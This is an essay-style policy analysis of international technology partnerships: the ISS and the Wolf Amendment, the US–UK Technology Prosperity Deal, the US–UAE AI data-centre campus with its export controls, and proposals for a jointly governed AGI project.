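The collapse of the Soviet Union gave both countries reasons to try again. In October 1992 they agreed on joint flights of the Shuttle and the Russian station Mir, and the next year the United States invited Russia to join its own planned station. According to NASA, American officials hoped to use Russian experience and lower the cost, and they also had foreign policy aims. These included keeping Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. The Shuttle docked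 with Mir from 1995 using a Russian development of the 1975 androgynous docking system.

In 1998, fifteen governments, including those of Canada, Japan and 11 European states, signed the agreement that governs the International Space Station. But the station's core is American and Russian. A Moscow factory built the first module, Zarya, and the United States paid for it. The Russian section has the main engines and fuel for keeping the station in orbit, while the American section supplies much of the electricity and has the gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady. Neither country could easily run the station alone, although American cargo craft have also raised its orbit.

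The partnership was less comfortable when only one side depended on the other. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on a Soyuz until SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. NASA bought about 70 Soyuz seats for roughly $4 billion, and the price per seat rose from about $20 million to about $90 million.

An American sanctions law passed in 2000 also restricted these payments to Russia for the station, because of Russian help to Iran's weapons programmes. Congress made an exception in 2005 and extended it several times. The station partners had agreed from the beginning to exchange goods and services instead of making payments where they could. In July 2022, NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, agreed to exchange crew seats in this way. A Russian flies on an American craft and an American on a Soyuz, without payment. If one type of craft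 cannot fly, each country can still have someone on the station to operate its equipment.

They signed that exchange less than five months after Russia invaded Ukraine. On the day of the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. His successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Neither threat led to a withdrawal. The export restrictions that the United States imposed that February also allowed officials to consider licences for government space cooperation case by case. The European Space Agency, by contrast, ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia within months. The Europeans could find other partners for the rover, though only with a long delay, but the station's partners could not replace each other.

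The two countries agreed in July 2026 to keep operating the International Space Station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). A year earlier, Roscosmos had expected to begin winding it down in 2028. Russian officials described a joint plan to end flights in late 2030, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, spoke of developing shared technical standards for the two countries' future stations. In August, Ревтов's *NASA и «Роскосмос» могут продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026) reported that NASA planned to extend the seat exchange by 12 to 18 months. By 12 November, the agencies had extended the agreement, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

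Air leaks on the International Space Station have caused the worst recent strain between the two countries' programs. The main leak is in a Russian module, and in 2024 a NASA advisory panel reported that American and Russian engineers disagreed about its cause and how dangerous it was. Each country is responsible for its own modules, which keeps designs separate, but a crack in any module endangers everyone aboard.

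### The Wolf Amendment

The United States has taken almost the opposite approach with China. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on NASA's budget, was concerned about espionage and human rights. Congress has repeated the ban in later spending laws. These laws allow an exception if NASA certifies in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials directly responsible for human rights abuses. The ban does not cover multilateral meetings.

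American fears had some basis. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral, and Loral's engineers helped to analyse the failure. The interface between a satellite and a rocket is narrow, but explaining the crash required the engineers to discuss guidance systems, which missiles also need. Loral later settled US government charges over the advice.

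The ban has sometimes discouraged more cooperation than the law prohibits. In 2013 NASA excluded Chinese citizens from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several astronomers threatened to boycott it. Wolf himself objected that the law did not cover individuals, and NASA reversed the decision. The exception has allowed a few small projects. NASA coordinated observations of China's landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and in 2023 it told American researchers that they could apply to study Moon rocks from China's Chang'e-5 mission. In 2025 two American universities were among the first foreign institutions to borrow samples. By comparison, NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to exchange lunar samples in 1971, during the Cold War.

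The amendment did not stop China's space programme. China has continuously crewed its own station, Tiangong, since 2022, and plans a lunar base with Russia. It would probably have built a station without the ban, because its plans date from 1992. The ban may have denied China some American technology, but nobody can show how much. It has certainly left Americans with less first-hand knowledge of Chinese engineering than they had of Soviet engineering after 1975.

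### Docking rings and model weights

Apollo–Soyuz had a visible product, a narrow interface and the backing of both leaders, but it ended after one flight. The space station also made the two countries depend on each other, and it has lasted through much worse relations. Two cases cannot prove that this dependence is why the station lasted, though Europe's decision to drop the Mars mission also suggests that dependence matters.

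A jointly trained AI model could meet two of these conditions fairly easily. It would be a visible product, and the partners could set a date for a public demonstration. Leaders could also support it, though that support could disappear, as support for joint space projects did in the late 1970s.

The narrow interface is a much greater problem for joint AI development. A docking ring reveals almost nothing about the engines behind it, but a model's weights contain nearly everything that the partners have built. Unlike a 20-tonne space station module, weights can also be copied over a network. A model with 300 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 600 gigabytes, which someone could copy in eight minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

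Copying a model also reduces the partners' dependence on each other. A country that leaves the space station loses the services the other provides, whereas one that takes a copy of the weights when it leaves an AI project can run and improve the model alone. The partners may need each other's chips, data or money until training ends, but most of that need disappears afterwards.

One way around this would be to split the model, with half of its layers in each country. For each token, machines in the first country would send those in the second a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes. The second country's machines would then compute the next token and send it back. Neither country could run the model alone, much as neither can easily run the space station alone.

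A model split between the two partners would be slow to use over such a distance, and slower to train. To train it on 17 trillion tokens, they would have to send about 540 million gigabytes in each direction, or roughly 560 gigabits per second continuously for 90 days. A partner could also record the numbers that cross the border and use them to train a replacement for the half it lacks, which is a form of distillation.

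Some proposals for a shared AI project would instead keep the weights in one guarded building. Its location matters because the host government could seize the machines. The space station avoids this problem because it is in orbit and each partner keeps legal control of its own modules.

A closer equivalent to the docking ring would be an agreement between two governments on how to score AI test results, with each testing its own models. This would protect the model weights, but it would be cooperation on risk, and neither country would gain a more capable model from it.

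## The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

The United States and Britain have shared nuclear secrets for decades, so joint development of AI ought to be easier for them than for a pair of rivals. They agreed to it in September 2025 in a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. Three months later the United States suspended the deal over a trade dispute that had little to do with AI. By late October 2026 they had resumed only part of the work.

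### What the governments undertook

President Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the memorandum on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The AI part of the text, which the White House published, lists eight areas of work.

| Undertaking on AI | Agencies named | Money |
|---|---|---|
| "Flagship" research programmes, with shared models and datasets for biotechnology, medicine and fusion | US energy department and three American research funders; UK technology department and UK Research and Innovation | "Joint funding opportunities", but no sum; time on both countries' public research computers |
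| Wider use of AI in science, including automated laboratories and shared computing | US energy department and National Science Foundation; UK technology department and UK Research and Innovation | Support through existing funders, but no sum |
| AI models for space missions | NASA and the UK Space Agency | None |
| Measurement and standards for AI models; exchanges of staff | The two AI institutes | None |
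| Exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models" | None | None |
| "Pro-innovation" rules and wider adoption of AI | None | None |
| Secure AI infrastructure and new hardware | None | None |
| Training for workers | None | None |

The research items are the most concrete, because the agencies they name already award grants and run computers. None of the eight items has a deadline, although the nuclear part of the same memorandum includes some, such as ending reliance on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.

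Ministers intended to set up a working group within six months of the memorandum becoming operative and to review progress within twelve, and these are the only deadlines that apply to AI. But the memorandum becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a May 2025 trade framework under which the United States lowered tariffs on British cars and other goods. Either government could therefore argue that the six months had never begun.

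The two governments described the deal's purpose differently. British ministers talked about cancer treatment and jobs. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

### The private investment

Two days before the signing, the British government announced £31 billion of private investment alongside the deal. The companies made these pledges themselves, and the memorandum does not mention them. The table lists the amounts reported in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*.

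| Company | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion, 2025–2028 | Data centres, a supercomputer in Essex and existing operations |
| Google | £5 billion over two years | A data centre in Hertfordshire, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centres, including one in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion by 2030 | Its British business and new research teams |
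| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres |
| Scale AI | £39 million over two years | A larger London headquarters |

These amounts add up to about £31.4 billion. The government credited the whole £31 billion to American companies, but AI Pathfinder is British, and the total falls below £31 billion without it. The announcement also included 120,000 Nvidia chips and Stargate UK, a data centre project involving OpenAI, without giving a price for either.

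Much of the money was not for new construction. Microsoft (2025) said that only $15 billion of its $30 billion was capital spending. Fortune (2025) reported that the rest would maintain and expand the company's British operations. Microsoft would presumably have spent some of that anyway.

Officials later gave much larger totals. In May 2026 the Department for Business and Trade told a parliamentary committee that American companies had committed £150 billion "as part of the deal". That appears to be the total for the whole state visit, including £90 billion that the investment firm Blackstone pledged over ten years, which was not specific to AI. A month later Peter Kyle, the business secretary, credited the deal with £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). It is unclear what he was counting.

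### The suspension

In mid-December 2025 the New York Times reported that the United States had paused work on the deal. Kratsios confirmed this on 16 December and said work would resume once Britain made substantial progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal. TechInformed pointed out that the memorandum's wording made this link possible. On 17 December the British government said it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

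The main disputes concerned tax, online safety and food. Britain's Digital Services Tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain, so most of the firms that pay it are American. The tax raises about £800 million a year, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. American officials also objected to the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content, and to British rules that keep out some American farm products.

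Suspending the deal was an easy way for Washington to apply pressure, since it had committed no money and had no legal duty to continue. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* suggests that the United States may have combined the two negotiations because Britain has little to offer in technology, or because it wanted concessions in several sectors at once. Both explanations could be true.

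### A partial revival

Civil nuclear work restarted first, in January 2026. In February the Financial Times reported that officials were also discussing a joint summit on fusion, according to Christy's summary for Reuters. But the rest of the deal was still on hold in May. Chris Bryant, Britain's trade minister, wrote that the ministerial working group would meet "when cooperation on the deal is resumed in full" (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026)). When an MP asked about the group again, a technology minister replied on 5 June only that ministerial discussions were continuing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

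The tax dispute escalated in late June, when Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on countries that impose digital services taxes (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026). By August Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, described this as a concession, but Britain apparently meant to keep the tax until an international replacement was ready. On 27 October, Kirkwood (2026) reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the governments were still deadlocked over the tax and online safety.

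A few AI projects have gone ahead. In September 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the US energy department's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory agreed to combine their work on AI, supercomputing and fusion. The agreement closely matches one of the research aims in the memorandum, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) gives no budget for it.

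Later that month the two defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, separate from the technology deal. The partnership brings together Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Much of the AI institutes' work was also separate from the deal. They had published a joint model test in July while most of the deal was on hold, so agencies that already worked together evidently did not need the memorandum to continue.

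In May 2026 the Department for Business and Trade reported that Google was on track to spend its £5 billion and that CoreWeave's Scottish project was advancing. But OpenAI pulled out of its British investment in April, according to a Guardian report that Kirkwood cites. Kirkwood also notes that the British public largely opposes building more data centres.

### The deals with Japan and South Korea

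The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan on 28 October 2025 and another with South Korea the next day. Both copied the British deal's non-binding form, promotion of AI exports, "pro-innovation" policies and partnership between AI institutes. The Asian deals left out conventional nuclear power, added supply chains for medicines and biotechnology, and gave more attention to keeping sensitive technology away from rivals.

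The Korean text included a promise to ease burdens on technology companies, such as restrictions on how they host data. The British memorandum did not cover the arguments over technology rules, but the United States used it as leverage in them.

Alongside the deal with Britain, American companies pledged to invest there, while Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in separate trade deals.

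Japan later obtained a research budget that Britain still lacks. In June 2026 it became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, an American programme that uses AI to speed up science, according to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The partnership is worth $1 billion over five years. Digital Watch's *Japan and US deepen AI science collaboration under Genesis Mission* says that the governments will reportedly split the cost, which would be about $100 million a year each if the split is even. American and Japanese laboratories had already formed working groups when the partnership was announced, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). The partnership shows that the American government will fund joint AI research with an ally, though there is no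 sign that the October memorandum was necessary for any of this.

### The nuclear break of 1946

Britain has lost access to an American technology programme before. In 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders initialled a second agreement, which promised full collaboration after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country.

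Britain decided to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in 1952. In October 1957 the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb a month later. Congress amended the Act in 1958 so that the United States could share weapons information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons by itself. Only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

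The new agreement had a much firmer legal basis than the wartime promises. It was binding, and Congress had changed the law to allow it, so a president could not end it simply by stopping work. Britain also had material to trade, and under later amendments it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in return for highly enriched uranium and tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. Scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories still meet in joint working groups, which gives people on each side a reason to defend the arrangement. In 2024 the governments removed the expiry date from the parts that had needed renewing.

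The agreement lasted, but it made Britain more dependent on the United States. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy for its bombers, and left the British without a replacement until Kennedy agreed to sell them Polaris. Britain now puts its own warheads on Trident missiles, which are drawn from a shared stock that the United States maintains. A British prime minister can order their use without American permission, but Britain could not easily keep the missiles working for long without American help.

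The Technology Prosperity Deal is closer to the promises of 1943 and 1944 than to the agreement of 1958, although it is public. It depends on one administration's goodwill, and Congress has not written any part of it into law. A binding agreement on a few research programmes, funded by both legislatures, would be harder to suspend over a food dispute. It would also take longer to negotiate than the technology deal, which Kyle boasted Britain had finished in three months.

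### Common capacity or dependence

British business groups see the deal as a way to obtain computing power that Britain could not afford alone. The CBI, which represents large employers, called the announcements a vote of confidence that could unlock billions of pounds. The British government is putting £45 million into Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research. Microsoft's planned capital spending is about 240 times as much, though Sunrise is only one of several public machines. British companies such as Nscale, Microsoft's partner on the Essex supercomputer, also gain.

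Critics object that Britain will not control what the Americans build. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, questions how sovereign infrastructure can be when American firms fund, build and run it. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, warns of lock-in, where a customer that has built its systems around one company's cloud finds it too expensive to leave. An ITPro analysis calls the partnership "strikingly unequal" because Britain receives capacity while the United States sets the standards.

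Having the machines in Britain helps because British planning, safety and privacy laws apply to them, and a foreign government cannot physically seize them. But American law can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and the most capable models come from American companies. A data centre in Essex is less useful if its owner cannot run the latest models there. The White House's attempt in September 2026 to delay British tests of new models showed how quickly access can come to depend on the US government.

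Britain would depend on American technology even without the deal. Its companies and hospitals would rent many of the same services from data centres in other countries, where British law has less reach. What Britain gives up in return for the deal may matter more. Kirkwood worries that the government will trade away its power to regulate technology companies. On the evidence so far, the memorandum itself would not be worth that concession. Google and CoreWeave kept investing while it was suspended, and the companies will own most of what they build, whereas the £800 million a year from the tax belongs to the British public. Avoiding a 100 per cent tariff is a much stronger reason to compromise, but Britain would then be protecting its exports rather than securing a partnership on AI.

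In *Build, don't beg*, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, argued in July 2026 that Britain should put more effort into making itself a good place to build and invest. He still wants the government to negotiate, but doubts that trade deals can remove the uncertainty. The nuclear history supports his argument, since Britain got its best terms after it had built its own hydrogen bomb. Britain has no equivalent in AI. Its health data is valuable, but approved American researchers can already use much of it. Its strongest asset in dealing with Washington may be the AI Security Institute, whose experience the Americans have repeatedly used.

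## The US–UAE AI campus

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are building AI capacity together but do very little joint research. Washington permits the sale of advanced American chips, and the UAE supplies land, electricity and money for a huge group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The project moved slowly at first because American officials held back the chips. It continued through a war with Iran in 2026, and the UAE ended that year with much better export terms than before.

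### The May 2025 framework

President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it will cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full size it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the campus, so American cloud companies could use it to serve much of Asia and Africa.

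The first project on the site is Stargate UAE, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt. G42, a state-backed Emirati technology company, is paying for the site, according to a Reuters story in The New Arab. G42's subsidiary Khazna develops the buildings. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. The site therefore has an Emirati landlord and mostly American tenants, though G42 also expected about a fifth of the chips for itself.

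In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, the White House said in May 2025. It is hard to tell whether this is happening. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that G42's cloud company, Core42, had 10 megawatts of capacity in Texas and 70 in upstate New York, but those sites already existed when the governments made the deal. Official totals are too broad to show whether the UAE is keeping its promise. The Emirati embassy puts the UAE's commitment to the whole partnership at $1.4 trillion, and the Commerce Department credits the UAE with over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States, a figure that almost certainly includes pledges.

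### How many chips, and how much is running

Only one of the chip numbers in circulation is an official licence figure.

| Figure | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for G42, November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Official |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | About 100,000 | Reported by Reuters |
| G42's earlier request | 100,000 a year | Reported |
| Full campus | Up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s | Estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND |
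| Delivered by May 2026 | A "first batch" | The UAE's ambassador, who gave no number |

The figure of 35,000 licensed chips comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and Heim's estimate from The National (2025). Heim's numbers work out at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 megawatts would support 100,000 chips, which matches the Reuters report in The Times of Israel, and the 35,000 licensed chips would need about 70 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts their power needs at 100 megawatts. The licensed chips would therefore use between a third and a half of the first 200 megawatts. Since July 2026 G42 has not needed a licence for each purchase, so 35,000 is no longer a ceiling and there may never be another official figure.

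On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts. (The 300 megawatts in the headline of MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) includes a separate site in Ajman.) Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling. No computing was reported in service on the campus. Emirati officials had hoped for more by then. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that 200 megawatts would open in 2026, and the embassy later forecast 500. But finishing the buildings within 19 months of the ground-breaking is fast.

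### The security conditions

American officials worried from the beginning that China would get the chips or the use of them. The deal was still not final in June 2025 because of security concerns. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) quotes a July Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve chips for G42. The department approved them in November but required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It does not publish the terms of individual licences, so outsiders cannot judge how rigorous the requirements were.

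The department replaced much of this system on 10 July 2026. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets approved organisations in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved organisations are Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, along with those companies' subsidiaries. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, even companies owned by the Emirati state. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that some press coverage missed this.

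The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. The two companies must become American by then or apply again, but the rule does not define what would make them American. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and in July Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a report that the company was considering selling shares to them.

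The restrictions on rented computing that the department announced before the Shenzhen summit took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, or a smaller number of newer chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

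This rule also applies to G42. The July approval waived the licence for buying chips but kept the separate controls on how buyers use them.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved buyers get chips without a licence | July 2026 rule | The seller, then the Commerce Department |
| No large-scale computing for Chinese companies without a licence | November 2026 rule | Chip sellers and data centre operators, who must investigate their customers |
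| American operators; computing reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers | May 2025 announcements | No public procedure |
| Identity checks on customers | May 2025 framework | Operators, with both governments working on the procedures |
| Tracking of chips and the work they do | G42's voluntary system, still a pilot | American officials, through data from G42 |

Companies that profit from the business do most of the checking. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but one small office could not inspect the work of 100,000 chips. G42's tracking system is meant to fill this gap. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it uses cryptography to record every job on a cluster and lets American officials see in real time who is using the chips. That would be closer to real verification than anything in the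 agreements between the United States and China. However, the system monitors the same company that is building it, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official who praised the system, described it as voluntary. It could also miss a Chinese customer who rents through a shell company whose paperwork appears legitimate.

### An export licence in place of a treaty

The 1958 nuclear agreement between the United States and Britain bound both governments. In Abu Dhabi, the duties a court could enforce fall mainly on companies and come from American export law, which still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States. A company may need permission to send a chip to the UAE, move it to a third country, or transfer it to someone else within the UAE, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions each time.

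This gives Washington much of what it would want from a treaty, such as reporting, penalties and limits on use, without a vote in the Senate. It also lets Washington change the terms without giving the UAE a formal say. The July rule took effect without public consultation, four days before its official publication, and the department could presumably remove a company from the list just as quickly. The November rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion may lose their favourable status.

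Threatening to withdraw gives the United States less leverage once the chips have arrived. It could stop new shipments, but it could not easily recover tens of thousands of chips from a building in Abu Dhabi. The threat works mainly because chips become outdated quickly and the UAE will want the next generation.

The UAE also has some leverage because it can delay its investments. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges. Each government has held back its contribution until it saw the other's, which may be reasonable without a treaty. Shipping in small batches also limits what either side can lose if the other stops.

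### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March it struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. A month later, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. There are no reports that Iran hit the campus.

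The attacks may change the campus's design. Stan recounts a September Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites across the country. Planners were discussing underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defences, and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or what it would cost. Khazna still completed its first two buildings on the campus and was preparing for the next phase there in December, so any dispersal would probably apply to later capacity.

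War also weakens the economic case. A Just Security article estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. It assumes that war adds a six-month delay, raises construction costs (excluding computers) by 10 per cent, and requires insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, which it calls conservative, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States.

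However, the war seems to have helped the UAE get better export terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July upgrade.

### The case for the campus

Supporters argue that countries will buy AI computing from someone, and that the United States is better off if they buy American. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that clear American standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. The UAE also has cheap energy and ample capital. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, doubts that the United States can win an AI race without such partners.

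The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, is only partly right when he says of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging." MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral, which Just Security interprets as an attempt to keep other options open. But a French data centre concerns Washington much less than a Chinese one would. G42's behaviour is stronger evidence for the supporters. In 2024 it accepted binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls as part of a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, and it probably would not have done so without the prospect of American chips.

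It is less clear that the United States gained anything more from the July concession. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The promise to make G42 American would be substantial because it would bring the company under closer American oversight, but the United States granted the approval first.

### Leakage to China

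Critics fear that Chinese companies will get chips through smuggling or, more easily, rent remote access to them. Just Security warned in July that the new rule had removed the limits on remote Chinese access, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needed. It was right to worry, and the November rule closed much of the gap, which suggests that the Commerce Department had come to share the concern, at least about data centres in general.

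Chinese customers still have some openings, since the department can license large ones case by case and smaller ones fall below the threshold. The campus has no customers yet, so it is too early to look there for evidence.

### Strategic computing abroad

A different objection is that the United States should keep its most important computing at home, whoever the customers are. Just Security argues that control over computing may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that American officials have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf if someone tries to steal a model's weights. The November rule did not help with this. It formally abolished an export control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but nobody had enforced.

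The Iranian strikes made the objection much more concrete. Supporters reply that enemies have always attacked valuable industries. An analysis by MEI, a Washington think tank on the Middle East, holds that the Gulf's basic advantages are unchanged. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026), by the same author, criticises proposals to move computing out of the region. Some companies evidently agree. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that Amazon, whose buildings Iran had hit, was planning up to 50 megawatts of data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

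These replies are fairly convincing for ordinary cloud services, which a company can copy to several regions and restore after an attack. They are weaker for training a frontier model or for military work, where a long interruption would be damaging and the weights are worth stealing. The United States could allow ordinary cloud services in the UAE and keep frontier training and military work at home, but the July rule does not distinguish between them. Matching investment would at least ensure that computing in the UAE did not come at the expense of American capacity, but no one has published figures that would confirm this.

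### Conflicts of interest

The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42. Before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, he bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The order of events does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision. Officials delayed the chips for months and approved far fewer than G42 had wanted, and the wartime alliance is a plausible reason for the later upgrade. But the president's family had a financial tie to the man whose company benefited, and the department acted without a vote in Congress or public consultation. Both facts make the arrangement easier for a later administration to attack. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the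 same treatment, and it would be hard to refuse them on security grounds alone.

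## Proposals to build or limit advanced AI jointly

Export licences like those for the Abu Dhabi campus mostly control who can use chips, and leave an approved buyer free to build what it likes. Some researchers and companies want governments to decide together how to build the most advanced AI, or whether anyone should build it yet. Some proposals would replace the race between countries with a shared project, while others would let each country keep its own developers but hold them to an agreed limit. No government has adopted either approach. The two overlap, because a shared project would do little to end the race unless its members also stopped building rival systems at home.

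### Designs for a shared project

The usual model for building advanced AI jointly is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where every member state has one vote and the laboratory publishes its results. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, uses Intelsat as the model instead. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members invested money, voted in proportion to their shares and divided the income. Forethought expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any paid work more cheaply than people, to have mainly commercial uses. A commercial body may therefore be a better guide than a physics laboratory.

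Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

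Two safeguards would protect the other founders from an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers can make that work, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

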